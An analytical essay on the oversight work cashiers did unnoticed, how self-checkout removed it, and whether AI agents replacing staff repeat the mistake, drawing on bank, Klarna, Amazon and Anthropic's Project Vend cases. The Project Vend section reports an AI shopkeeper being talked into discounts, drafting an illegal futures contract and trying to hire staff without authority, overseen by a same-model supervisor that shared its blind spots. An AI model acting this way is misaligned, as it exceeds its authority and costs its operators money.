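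If most Long Beach shops have no machines running, the city's theft figures can show what happens when shops close self-checkout, but not whether one attendant for every three machines reduces losses. To find out, a chain would need to compare shrink at its Long Beach shops that kept their machines with shrink at similar shops in neighbouring cities. Costa Mesa's council plans to review its own law in 2027 and could ask retailers for those figures.

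Rhode Island may offer a better test because its staffed-till ratio doesn't apply after 8 p.m. Retailers with missed-scan cameras could compare the hour before 8 p.m. with the hour after, both before and after January 2027. If extra staffed tills reduce losses, missed scans should fall in the earlier hour and change much less in the later one.

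## What were cashiers doing that nobody had counted?

Shops needed scales, prompts, cameras, gates and attendants to make up for a missing cashier because the cashier had been doing several jobs at once. Those jobs could be divided differently, but seven oversight functions cover most of what retailers and their staff have described.

### Seven functions at one till

A cashier's most basic function is checking every item. Cashiers have to pick up each item to scan it, so every basket gets something close to a full audit at no extra cost. At self-checkout, no employee touches most of the goods, so a small but steady number of items go unscanned and stock records no longer match the shelves. Cashiers miss items too. At the American chain in ECR Retail Loss's 2011 study, most of those misses came from bad barcodes or carelessness, not dishonesty.

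A cashier also deters theft just by being there. A customer hiding a steak in a bag has to get it past someone who is looking at their shopping. Without a cashier, some customers try to steal who otherwise wouldn't. Knowledge at Wharton cites a survey by LendingTree, an American loan marketplace, in which 15% of self-checkout users admitted stealing at the machines, and 44% of those planned to do it again. The figures don't show how many of them a cashier would have stopped.

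Cashiers also corrected honest mistakes. When a tin doesn't beep, the cashier scans it again, and the customer may never know that anything went wrong. In the LendingTree survey, 21% had taken an item by accident at self-checkout, and most of them did not put it right. Mistakes that cost the customer money are even harder to see. If one customer scans a tin of soup twice and another forgets to scan one, the stock count comes out right, although the shop has overcharged one person and undercharged the other.

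Some sales need a decision from someone with authority. The shelf label may give a lower price than the till, a voucher may have expired yesterday, or the barcode on a bag of rice may not scan. A cashier can settle the matter or call someone who can. A self-checkout machine stops for the exceptions its designers foresaw, such as wine. For the rest, customers must wait for the attendant, put the item back or decide for themselves. Waiting creates a queue, and bagging the rice anyway results in a missed scan. In the 2011 survey, 46% of the 955 attendants said that customers had trouble with barcodes at least once an hour.

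A cashier who has struggled to scan the same brand of rice five times in a morning knows that the packet is at fault and can tell a manager. Each self-checkout customer sees the problem only once, so it can go on for weeks. ECR Retail Loss advised retailers to find the products that kept failing to scan and raise the problem with manufacturers, a formal version of what an attentive cashier already does.

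Santiago Gallino, who studies retail operations at the Wharton School, gives another example of cashiers noticing and reporting problems. When they ask customers whether they found everything they needed, managers learn from the answers what the shop is getting wrong. He told Knowledge at Wharton that self-checkout loses this contact completely. The loss may be smaller than he suggests, because many cashiers ask out of habit and never pass the answer on. Machines also keep better records than people. If a retailer gave someone the job of searching its alerts for the products that failed most often, that person could find the rice faster than any cashier.

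Cashiers also calm conflict. A grocery cashier in Georgia told Moradi and colleagues that some customers got angry and called the machine a waste of time, and that his job was to "make them calm" and sort out the problem. Part of this work is new, since the machine provoked the anger. But a cashier at a staffed till can also prevent a quarrel, for example by explaining why a voucher won't work before the customer has packed everything. When nobody does this, there may be more abuse of staff, more abandoned trolleys and perhaps more calls to the police.

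The seventh function is limiting how fast errors can pass. Suppose head office prices a €20 box of dishwasher tablets at €2 by mistake. A cashier who notices at the second box and calls a manager limits the loss at that till to €36. Customers at self-checkout have little reason to mention the error, and the shop could sell all 40 boxes on the shelf, losing €720, before an employee looks. A barcode-swapping trick can spread in the same way, because several people can use it at once. This function is the most speculative of the seven, because none of the retail studies measured it and cashiers presumably let plenty of wrong prices through.

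### What shops had written down

Shops had trained cashiers to do some of this, including BOB and LISA, the checks under and inside the trolley, so those checks were not hidden oversight functions. The table separates what shops appear to have taught from what they left to the cashier. This division is a judgement based on interviews and surveys, and it will differ between chains.

| Function | Usually trained or documented | Usually left to the cashier |
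|---|---|---|
| Checking every item | Scanning, and looking in and under the trolley | Spotting a leaking carton or a label that looks wrong |
| Deterring theft | Little, until attendants had to do it deliberately | Being close to the customer throughout the sale |
| Correcting mistakes | How to cancel or repeat a scan | Noticing the mistake |
| Deciding exceptions | Age checks and voucher rules | Judging a case that the rules don't cover |
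| Reporting patterns | Asking whether customers found everything | Connecting one failed scan with the next, and telling someone |
| Calming conflict | General customer service | Heading off a quarrel before it starts |
| Limiting the speed of errors | Nothing | All of it |

Managers at some shops timed cashiers at the till, but no retailer in these studies seems to have measured how much stock the BOB and LISA checks saved. A planner who wanted to include the two checks in the case for self-checkout would have found them in the training material, but with no figure for how much they saved.

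Some of the knowledge did reach the attendants. In the 2011 survey, 79% of those who answered said their training had covered theft and stock loss. Of the attendants with this training, 96% had learned about unscanned items, 72% about customers who ring up a cheaper product, 72% about "push-throughs", in which a thief pushes a trolley out through the checkout area, and only 40% about card fraud. A retailer could name and describe all of these abuses, but it is much harder to write a training module on sensing that something about a basket is odd.

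### Savings every week, losses once a year

The wage savings were large and quick. ECR Retail Loss put checkouts at about 80% of a supermarket's labour costs, and manufacturers said the machines would pay for themselves within one to two years. Losses take longer to notice, because a shop that counts its stock once a year may not discover a loss until 12 months after it happened, when nobody can establish the cause.

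The first count after installation also understates the problem. Suppose a supermarket counts its stock at the start of every January and installs machines at the start of June. By the following January, it has had the machines for only seven of the 12 months that the count covers. If self-checkout raises shrink by 0.26 percentage points, as in the 2026 study of 39 retailers, the count will show a smaller rise:

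0.26 × 7 ÷ 12 = 0.15 percentage points

At the example supermarket, which has €20 million in annual sales, that is about €30,000, which could easily be mistaken for an ordinary bad year. The full effect appears only in the next count, 19 months after installation. By then, if the manufacturers were right about the payback period, the machines might already have paid for themselves on paper.

Different managers may also be responsible for the savings and the losses. Whoever runs the checkouts can show a lower wage bill, while the loss-prevention team has to explain missing stock that could have been stolen, lost at the checkout or thrown away. The retail employee who told Beck that operations staff could "dismiss or refute" the cost of self-checkout was describing a dispute in which only one department had reliable figures.

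### A theft that doesn't happen leaves no record

More frequent stock counts would solve the timing problem, but they still couldn't measure the losses cashiers had prevented. If a customer thinks about hiding a steak, sees the cashier and pays for it, the till records an ordinary sale. A shop with low shrink could have good cashiers or honest customers, and it can't tell which from its own records.

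The sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson gave a general account of this in *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (1979). They wanted to explain why crime in the United States had risen in the 1960s while many of the conditions people blamed for it, such as poverty, were improving. They argued that a theft requires someone inclined to steal, something worth taking, and the absence of a capable guardian, all at the same place and time. Crime can therefore rise even if the number of would-be thieves stays the same. For instance, as more women took jobs outside the home, more houses stood empty during the day, which gave burglars more targets.

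A guardian in this sense is usually an ordinary person who is there for some other reason, like a neighbour in the garden or a cashier at a till, and rarely a police officer. Cohen and Felson noted that people easily overlook guardianship because its usual sign is that nothing happens.

Applied to a shop, the theory predicts that theft will rise after self-checkout arrives, even if the customers and goods stay the same. It explains less about honest mistakes, which need no offender. It also doesn't specify how capable a guardian has to be. Self-checkout areas still have an attendant, but a person can be a few metres away without guarding anything. ECR Retail Loss warned that attendants who deal with constant problems become "reactive problem solvers rather than proactive guardians of control".

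### One movement, several jobs

Cashiers spent almost no separate time on oversight. An analyst timing a cashier moving a tin from the belt to the bag would have recorded both seconds as scanning. In those two seconds the cashier also checked the item, showed the customer that someone was paying attention, and had a chance to notice a wrong price. A planner who divided the job into tasks by the minutes they took would have given oversight a value of zero.

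The sociologists Star and Strauss (1999) argued more broadly in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* that no work is visible or invisible in itself, because people always see it "through a selection of indicators", such as straining muscles or a finished product. The indicators change with the setting, and at a till they might be items per minute and queue length. Talking About Organizations, a podcast on management research, identifies three situations in the article. People may see the product of the work but not the worker, the worker but not the product, or neither. A cashier's oversight fits the second situation, because hundreds of people see the cashier every day but nobody can point to the thefts that didn't happen.

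The people who plan a job also tend to work away from where it is done. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel distinguishes "work-as-imagined", how people assume a job should go, from "work-as-done", what actually happens. He traces the idea to French ergonomists of the 1950s. In *Can we ever imagine how work is done?* (2017), Hollnagel argues that the gap causes little trouble when people plan their own day, because they soon notice that the plan was wrong and adjust it. The gap is much harder to close when head office plans work for people elsewhere, using late and incomplete information.

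Hollnagel also observes that organisations investigate work when it goes wrong, often because they have to, and hardly ever when it goes right. A shop would look closely at a till with €200 missing but see no reason to study one where nothing was ever missing, although that cashier may have had the most to teach. He wants managers to find out what shapes the work and manage how much it varies. He considers it impossible to make the plan match reality perfectly, because working conditions keep changing.

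The mistake is best known as the "doorman fallacy", a name that Rory Sutherland, vice-chair of the advertising agency Ogilvy, used in his 2019 book *Alchemy*. Sutherland (2018) had already argued, in *Reducing activities to their core misses the point*, that a hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door ignores the doorman's wider role and his value to the hotel and its guests. In the book's version, which *Cognitive capacity in the age of AI* summarises, a consultant defines the job as opening the door and recommends a sliding one. But a doorman may also hail taxis, recognise regular guests and keep an eye on who comes in.

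The doorman story is a good illustration but weak evidence. It describes an imaginary hotel, and Sutherland named the fallacy long after shops had installed self-checkout. It also provides no way to tell which jobs have valuable hidden functions. Lift operators presumably greeted people and noticed strangers too, but few buildings have hired them back. The story is most useful as a reason to ask what else a person does before accepting the obvious description of their job.

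### What the designers left for the attendant

This explains why planners overlooked parts of the cashier's job, but not why the attendant couldn't keep doing them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge offered an explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which she wrote about industrial plants and aircraft before any shop had installed self-checkout. A designer who considers the operator unreliable tries to automate the job and leaves the operator with whatever was too hard to automate. Bainbridge calls the result "an arbitrary collection of tasks", with little thought given to how anyone is supposed to do them together.

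A self-checkout attendant's work is much like that. Age checks, security tags, frozen screens and cancelled scans have nothing in common except that the machine can't handle them. Bainbridge also wrote that removing the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder, and her reasons apply fairly well to a checkout.

One of them concerns attention. Operators who control a plant by hand notice when a reading they are using behaves oddly, but they may be poor at noticing changes in readings they don't need. Likewise, a cashier notices the goods because the job is to handle them, while an attendant has to make a separate effort to watch goods that someone else is handling. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. At self-checkout, that limit matters mainly in quiet spells, because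 at busy times the attendant has too much to watch.

Automation can also hide a failure. In an industrial plant, automatic controls may compensate for a developing fault until it is too large to correct. Self-checkout can hide a failure without compensating for it. If the scale misses an unscanned steak, the machine completes the sale and prints a normal receipt, so the only sign of a problem is the steak in the bag.

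Bainbridge also worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. Shops may face the same problem when their former cashiers leave. An attendant who has never worked at a till may not know what a suspicious basket looks like. The interviews can't test this, because everyone Moradi and colleagues spoke to had also worked at staffed tills.

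Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a solution that made the original problem worse. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend the idea beyond automation to the usual remedies, including training, procedures and better design. A new camera that sends an attendant more alerts can be such an irony if answering them takes time the attendant would have spent looking around.

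Cashiers got tired, hurried when the queue grew, and sometimes let friends through without scanning everything. But Bainbridge's argument holds even if they were poor overseers, as long as the new job makes the same oversight harder.

### When Dutch trams lost their conductors

*Crime prevention that works* (van Andel, 1988), an evaluation for the Dutch Ministry of Justice, describes an earlier, similar case on the country's public transport. Transport companies removed conductors in 1963 to save money, and drivers took over selling and checking tickets. From 1966 the companies installed machines for passengers to stamp their own tickets. New trams had several doors, so many passengers no longer passed the driver. Fare-dodging and vandalism grew.

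In 1984 the government decided to put staff back on public transport. Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague hired about 1,200 young people to inspect tickets, answer questions and keep order on trams and metros. On the buses, passengers again had to board at the front and show the driver a ticket.

| Where | Who checked | Fare-dodgers before | Fare-dodgers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam trams | Roving inspectors who could fine | 17.7% | 9.0% |
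| Amsterdam metro | Roving inspectors who could fine | 23.5% | 6.5% |
| Rotterdam trams | Roving inspectors who could fine | 5.8% | 3.7% |
| Rotterdam metro | Staff stationed there mainly to help and deter | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| The Hague trams | Inspectors who stayed on one tram and could not fine | 13.7% | 9.5% |
| Amsterdam buses | The driver | 9.2% | 1.7% |
| Rotterdam buses | The driver | 3.8% | 1.3% |
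| The Hague buses | The driver | 14.1% | 2.4% |

Buses had the largest falls in Rotterdam, The Hague and Amsterdam, though the metro came fairly close in Amsterdam. Bus drivers saw every ticket, while inspectors on trams and metros saw only a sample.

The Hague's trams show why authority matters. Passengers soon learned that the inspectors couldn't fine them and could at most make them buy a ticket or get off. They could also see the inspectors through the window and wait for the next tram, since the city never had enough staff to cover more than a fifth of its services.

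Passengers, though, noticed the greatest improvement in safety where staff stayed in one place for longer, on The Hague's trams and in Rotterdam's metro stations. Graffiti inside the Rotterdam stations fell by about 30%. Stationary staff were better than roving inspectors at discouraging vandals but worse at catching fare-dodgers. A conductor on every tram had once done both for one wage, and the companies were now trying to replace both functions.

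After the change, the share of passengers who had recently seen someone attacked or harassed fell from 11% to 3%, and the share who had been victims fell from 5% to 2%. But the share who sometimes felt unsafe fell only from 27% to 24%. People may regain confidence in a service much more slowly than they lose it.

The evaluation had no comparison city. Other campaigns against vandalism were running at the same time, and some companies had already hired all the inspectors for certain routes by the first passenger survey. The best-controlled result comes from a three-week comparison of only two tram lines in Amsterdam, which were nearly identical. Inspectors rode one line 29% of the time and never boarded the other. Trams on the line without inspectors took about 15% longer to clean. At street level in Rotterdam, the number of broken shelter windows doubled over the period, so some vandals may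 just have moved.

Oversight was cheaper when it was part of a job that somebody was already doing. The inspectors cost 49 million guilders a year and saved or brought in 14.5 to 16.5 million in fares, fines and avoided vandalism, roughly a third of their cost. The bus drivers' checks cost 6.1 million, mainly because slower boarding meant putting on extra buses, and recovered 3.6 million, or 59%.

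Van Andel also lists 21 million guilders of savings on unemployment payments. Even with those savings, the inspectors cost more than the benefits they produced. The savings figure also looks generous, because only half of the recruits had been unemployed. If the savings came only from those 600 or so people, they work out at 35,000 guilders each, almost as much as the 36,000 it cost to employ each of them. Other recruits may have left jobs that unemployed people then filled, which would make the figure easier to believe.

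### Did retailers know and accept the risk?

If new inspectors recovered only a third of their cost, as the Dutch accounts indicate, the transport companies may have been right to remove the conductors, at least financially. Retailers could likewise argue that they knew customers without cashiers would steal and make mistakes, and that the savings in wages were worth it.

There is good evidence that people in the industry expected losses. Engineers would not have put scales in the machines if they had trusted every customer. In 2011, ECR Retail Loss found three camps. One feared a lot of theft, another thought customers would be about as accurate as cashiers, and a third accepted that losses might rise but expected to save more than that on staff. By then the trade press had quoted Walmart managers on "an unbelievable increase in shoplifting" at machines without weight checks. In 2009, the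 researchers Evans and Deyle had told an industry conference that theft by outsiders was 20% to 65% higher in American shops with self-checkout. Gallino says the grocery executives he talks to understand shrink and take it into account.

A retailer didn't need exact figures to make a sensible choice. Suppose a cashier costs €15 an hour, and self-checkout saves the example supermarket the cost of staffing two tills for 12 hours a day, after paying for attendants. Before counting the cost of the machines, it saves about €131,000 a year, against extra losses of roughly €50,000. A manager who guessed the losses at half or double their true size would have made the same decision. But if the shop can close only one till, it saves €66,000, and a manager who guessed double the true losses could mistake a profit for a loss.

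But few retailers seem to have checked whether their guess was right, and in 2018 Beck was still finding companies without useful data. A company that knowingly accepts a risk would normally want to know how large it turned out to be. Retailers may have been confident that the savings were huge, but without measurements they could also believe, as manufacturers encouraged them to, that there was no extra loss at all.

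Retailers that knew about theft didn't necessarily know everything cashiers did. They could have budgeted for stolen steaks without thinking about overcharged customers, unreported barcode faults or quarrels at the machines. Gallino thinks retailers find customer loyalty harder to quantify than shrink, and that many don't carefully measure how much inconvenience customers will tolerate. Many companies probably made a deliberate choice about theft but overlooked several other losses.

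Internal documents from before the machines arrived would give the best evidence. If a retailer's business case included a figure for extra shrink, the company knew about the risk, and comparing that figure with later losses would show how well the company understood it. If the business case listed only machines, maintenance and wages, the company either didn't know about the risk or didn't want to know. Records of what the retailer did next would also help, because one that expected higher losses would have had reason to count stock more often in the first shops with self-checkout and to leave similar shops unchanged for comparison.

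Dollar General began its retreat from self-checkout with the 300 shops that had the most shoplifting, which suggests that its original plan gave too little weight to differences in theft between shops. A company weighing theft against wages would have kept the machines out of the shops where theft was already worst, or put more attendants there. But shoplifting may also have become worse in those shops after the machines went in. The company could check this by comparing their shrink before installation with the average for the rest of the chain.

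## Does the same thing happen when AI replaces staff?

A company that replaces staff with an AI agent repeats the shops' mistake only if the staff used to catch something that nobody catches once they have gone. Suppose an agent takes over from the clerk who paid suppliers' invoices. If the clerk used to catch changes in suppliers' bank details and now nobody does, the company has lost oversight. Other problems can arise without that loss. If the agent misreads €1,200 as €12,000, it isn't yet able to do the job. If managers planned for 1,000 invoices a month and 1,500 arrive, they made a poor forecast. If the company uses the agent as an excuse for job cuts it wanted anyway, the staff have a labour dispute.

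When an AI agent pays a fraudulent invoice, it is hard to tell whether the agent was unable to catch the fraud or was never told to do a check that staff used to do. The company can test this by telling the agent to compare the bank details on every invoice with those on the supplier's previous invoice. If the agent then catches the fraud, it was able to do the check all along, and the company had left it out of the instructions. If the agent still pays, a person has to do the check.

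Four well-known cases went wrong in different ways, although the headlines made them all look like stories about trusting AI too much. It isn't clear how much, if anything, went wrong at Klarna, one of the four.

### Commonwealth Bank misjudged its calls

In June 2025, Australia's largest bank, Commonwealth Bank, put an AI "voice bot" on its customer enquiry line. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot asked callers what they wanted and passed them to a specialist if they needed one. In July the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs.

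The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union's members said calls were increasing, and the bank was offering overtime and getting team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank withdrew the job cuts.

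The bank told Information Age that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It apologised to the 45 employees, who could stay, move to another job in the bank or still take redundancy. The union was more specific, saying management had admitted it hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for several months.

That is a forecasting error. Neither side mentioned mistakes by the bot or mistakes that the 45 employees used to catch. The employees could choose to stay in their roles, so the bank may never have had to run the phone line without them.

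The bank hasn't published its call figures, but a made-up example shows how easy this forecast is to get wrong. Suppose a call centre takes 1,000 calls a day: 300 simple ones that last two minutes each and 700 complicated ones that last eight. That is 6,200 minutes of work. If a bot handles all the simple calls, the number of calls drops by 30%, but the work drops by only 600 minutes, or about 10%. A manager who cut staff in line with calls would cut about three times as many people as the drop in work justified. If complicated calls then rose by a tenth, to 770 a day, staff would have 6,160 minutes of work, almost as much as before the bot.

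Self-checkout left cashiers with the larger orders, and the bank's case resembles it in this effect on workload, but not in any loss of oversight.

The case was also small. The 45 jobs were less than 2% of the bank's 2,400 contact-centre staff, and the bank had about 220 unfilled frontline jobs at the time. The wider dispute has grown since. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports that the heads of Australia's four biggest banks faced two days of questions in parliament in November 2026 over thousands of job cuts linked to AI and offshoring.

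*Commonwealth Bank has mapped every task* (Neely, 2026) describes how the bank now plans such changes by breaking every role down into tasks and skills. Neely, a consultant, argues that this is the right level of detail because AI automates tasks, not whole jobs. This approach should help the bank avoid another forecast like the one in 2025. But a list of tasks can still leave out oversight that happens as part of another task, as a cashier's does.

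### Klarna hired people and gave AI more of the work

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, announced in February 2024 that a chatbot built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Fortune (2024) reported that the bot handled two-thirds of customer service chats, that the average conversation had fallen from 11 minutes to two, and that repeat enquiries were down 25%.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, and "what you end up having is lower quality". CX Dive reported that Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers who wanted to could always speak to a person.

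Many accounts exaggerate both the replacement and the rehiring at Klarna. Information Age wrote that Klarna had replaced customer service staff with chatbots and then rehired some of them. But heise's *After AI offensive* reports that several thousand human agents remained, so customers never had only the AI to turn to. Siemiatkowski later said nobody lost a job, because the agents Klarna stopped using worked for outside companies, which moved them to other work. CX Dive, which reported this, had earlier written that Klarna laid off workers. The company's own staff fell from 7,000 to 3,000, and in May 2025 it was still not replacing employees who left, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025). The new customer service agents were freelancers.

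The AI has also taken on a larger share of the work since the supposed reversal. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). The consultancy WhiteSight (2026), citing Klarna's annual report and press releases, says the assistant now handles 80% of chats with no fall in customer satisfaction. That leaves about a fifth of chats for people to answer, down from a third when Klarna was announcing its return to human service.

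If the satisfaction figures are right, measured quality held up while AI took over most of the work. According to CX Dive, Klarna told investors in the same month as Siemiatkowski's remark about lower quality that satisfaction had stayed steady and that the cost of customer service had fallen to $0.19 per transaction, from $0.32 two years earlier. The chatbot had been running for only about half of those two years, so part of the saving may have come from something else.

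Siemiatkowski and the earnings report could both be right, because an average can stay level while a few customers get much worse service. Suppose that 95 out of 100 customers have a simple question, get an answer without waiting and rate the service 0.1 points higher on a five-point scale. The other five have a difficult problem, such as a stranger who has opened an account in their name, and rate it two points lower. The average hardly moves:

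(95 × 0.1 − 5 × 2) ÷ 100 = −0.005 points

Julie Geller, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, gave CX Dive a more favourable explanation. She thinks satisfaction held because Klarna gave the AI the frequent, simple requests and left the hard ones to people. If the 11-minute figure included the hard cases, this division of work would also make the two-minute average look better than it is. The fall in repeat enquiries is also ambiguous, because customers may stop writing when their problem is solved or when they give up.

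Klarna hasn't said how quality fell, so outsiders can't tell whether it lost an oversight function. One hint that it did is that its spokesperson described the new job as combining customer service with "real-time product feedback". Cashiers reported patterns to managers without anyone counting it, and Klarna has now written that work into the role. But the phrase may only have been meant to make the job sound interesting, and Klarna may have had good feedback from its chat records all along.

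Klarna could settle much of this by publishing satisfaction and error rates for its hardest 5% of cases, both before February 2024 and today.

### Who checked the bill in Amazon's shops?

Amazon's Just Walk Out shops used cameras and sensors to replace both the cashier and the customer's scanning. The Information reported that people in India had reviewed about 70% of transactions in 2022, which made the system look like a trick, with human cashiers watching from another continent.

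*Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* gives the figure slightly differently, as about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-2022. Amazon had aimed for 20 to 50, so the system needed 14 to 35 times as many reviews as planned. If some sales needed several reviews, people reviewed fewer than 70% of sales.

Amazon called the reports untrue and said that the employees who label its data "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". That doesn't rule out employees reviewing recordings after customers have left. But Amazon also said that its algorithms produce the receipts automatically, which is hard to reconcile with people correcting a large share of them.

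The timing of the receipts is weak evidence. They arrived between a few minutes and a few hours after the customer left, according to Fortune (2024). A delay of hours would give people time to review a basket, but slow software could also cause it, and Amazon said it was working on faster receipts. The number of bills that reviewers changed before customers paid would show who was right, but Amazon's statement doesn't include it.

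Amazon did not overlook the need for oversight in either version. If The Information was right, the company paid about 1,000 people to check the baskets. The technology was less accurate than Amazon needed and improved more slowly than the company expected.

However, customers lost a check of their own. At a till they can see each price as it comes up and object before they pay. In a Just Walk Out shop, someone buying a week's groceries had to remember hours later whether they had taken two jars of sauce or three. In April 2024 Amazon said it was removing the system from its Fresh supermarkets and expanding its Dash Cart, a trolley with a screen that keeps a running total. Amazon presented the screen as a budgeting aid, but it also lets shoppers catch an overcharge.

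Amazon had commercial reasons for the switch too. Dilip Kumar, who co-invented Just Walk Out, told Fortune (2024) that the trolleys would always cost less, because their cost depends on the number of shoppers, while cameras must cover the whole floor. Changing a shop's layout also meant retraining the system. The company kept Just Walk Out for small shops and was still investing in it, according to Forrester's *No, Amazon Isn’t Killing Just Walk Out*. By then, other companies were using it in more than 140 shops, and a stadium in Seattle reported 85% more transactions per game. That suggests the system suited people buying a drink at half-time, though it doesn't show how many were billed correctly.

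### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI agent ran a small shop for the company's staff. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with its partner Andon Labs, which tests how well AI agents run businesses. The agent, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while people stocked the shelves. The experiment shows which kinds of human help an agent-run shop needed, but it can't show what happens when staff leave, because nobody lost a job to the agent.

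The shop lost money in the first phase, which Anthropic reported in June 2025. Claudius gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them and sold tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius", but saw clear ways to improve it.

Some of the failures came from missing information and procedures. For the second phase, Anthropic let Claudius always see what each item had cost and required it to research prices and delivery times before replying to a request. Claudius then charged higher prices and quoted longer delivery times, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic concluded it had rediscovered that "bureaucracy matters". By December 2025 the shop had branches in New York and London.

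Much of the first phase's trouble came from a missing procedure, judging by what improved once the agent was asked to do the check. But Anthropic can't say how much each change contributed, because it also switched to newer models and employees had grown tired of haggling.

Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, partly to stop Claudius giving things away. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. A 20% discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2, whereas a refund costs it $10, so the fall in discounts may not have saved anything. Anthropic suspects that Cash hindered the business, which made money anyway.

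Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. If a worker and a supervisor each miss 10% of bad deals and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same deals, 10% get through, and the supervisor adds only a record of approval.

That is roughly what happened with the onions. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash welcomed the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Then another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures, and Cash cancelled the deal. Separately, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Again a colleague noticed, and added that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

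These two incidents come closest to the hidden oversight at a staffed till. Anthropic had planned one human check, which was that Claudius could not make payments and had to ask a person before every purchase. As far as the account shows, nobody was assigned to check its contracts for breaches of commodity law, and a bystander happened to know the law. A model of that generation might well have identified the problem too if someone had told it to check whether each contract was legal.

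Both models are more than a year old, and current models would probably avoid many of these errors. It is less certain that a company would know which checks to ask them to make.

### Four cases and one possible loss of oversight

| Case | What AI took over | What went wrong | Main cause | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | Sorting incoming calls | Calls rose while the bank was planning to cut 45 jobs | Poor forecast, which a labour dispute brought to light | The 45 jobs, for those who wanted them |
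| Klarna | Two-thirds of chats, later 80% | "Lower quality", with no details | Unclear; perhaps lost handling of exceptions and complaints | A person for any customer who asks |
| Just Walk Out | Working out what each customer took | Too many human reviews, and late receipts | Limited accuracy; customers also lost a chance to check the bill | In large shops, a running total on the trolley |
| Project Vend | Buying, pricing and selling | Sales at a loss, and a contract that broke the law | Limited ability and missing procedures | Procedures, and help from colleagues |

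Of these cases, only Klarna may have lost human oversight by removing people, and the evidence for that is one vague remark. These cases alone don't support the claim that companies are already repeating the self-checkout mistake with AI.

But none of the companies published the figures needed to detect such a loss, which are error rates for the same kind of case before and after the change, including errors that customers never noticed. Beck had the same problem with retailers' figures in 2011. Four cases from the news also can't show how common either outcome is, because companies that replace staff smoothly rarely make the news. For now, we have to base the comparison between checkouts and agents mostly on how each works.

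### An agent is not a shopper

An untrained shopper can gain from an unscanned item, but an AI agent that pays an invoice twice keeps none of the money. The company also chooses the agent, instructs it and can switch it off, so the main cause of losses at self-checkout seems to be absent.

But the customers and suppliers an agent deals with may gain from its mistakes. A supplier gains from a double payment just as a shopper gains from an unscanned steak. In Project Vend, customers talked Claudius into discounts, tried to buy gold bars below the market price, and convinced it without evidence that a whole department had voted for their choice of name for the chief executive. Anthropic thinks many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice.

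How closely an AI agent resembles self-checkout depends on its job. The resemblance is close where an outsider profits from a mistake, as with refunds, invoices and insurance claims. No outsider profits when an agent misfiles meeting notes, so its mistakes should be more like the accidental ones a tired clerk makes.

A bigger advantage is that an agent can log every document it opens and every payment it makes. A till has no record of an unscanned tin, and a grocer who learns of a new barcode trick can't check what earlier customers put in their bags. If a company discovers in June that a fraudster has been sending invoices with altered bank details, it can search all the invoices since January, list every one whose details changed, and ring those suppliers the same afternoon.

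However, somebody has to read the log, and it covers only what reached the agent. The clerk the agent replaced may have known from a phone call that a supplier had closed for the summer, and so wondered why it was sending invoices in August.

Agents also improve much faster than self-checkout tills. Losses on each €100 spent there hardly changed between 2018 and 2024, while Claudius went from losing money to mostly profitable weeks in about half a year. A company can immediately add a missing check to an agent's instructions, whereas a supermarket had to buy cameras or retrain thousands of attendants.

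This is the best reason to expect that any oversight lost to AI agents will come back sooner than it did in shops, but it applies only to checks that someone has noticed are missing. Just Walk Out also shows the risk of planning around improvements that haven't arrived yet, because Amazon expected the number of reviews to fall faster than it did.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

In other ways, agents could do more damage than self-checkout. For example, a company can run many copies of the same agent, and the copies tend to fail together.

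Suppose a company has 50 offices, each with its own accounts clerk, and a fraudster sends the same forged invoice to all of them. Each clerk has a 10% chance of paying it, independently of the others. Now suppose the company uses 50 copies of one AI agent instead, and the agent also has a 10% chance of paying any given forged invoice. If the copies behave identically, either all of them pay or none do.

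| | 50 clerks | 50 identical agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that pay | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that none pay | 0.5% | 90% |
| Chance that more than 12 pay | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance that all 50 pay | Practically zero | 10% |

The average loss is the same, and in nine cases out of ten the agents do better. But a fraudster can keep trying. With ten different forgeries, there is a 65% chance that at least one fools the agent, and the fraudster can then send that one to all 50 offices. A forgery that fools one clerk will fail with most of the others, and any clerk who catches it may ring head office to warn the rest.

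Real copies don't behave quite identically, because their answers vary and each office may give its agent different instructions. Shared mistakes also happen without AI, as when a wrong price from head office reaches every till in a chain at once. One corrected instruction can protect all 50 offices within minutes, but the mistake can do harm until someone notices it, and fewer people are now in a position to notice.

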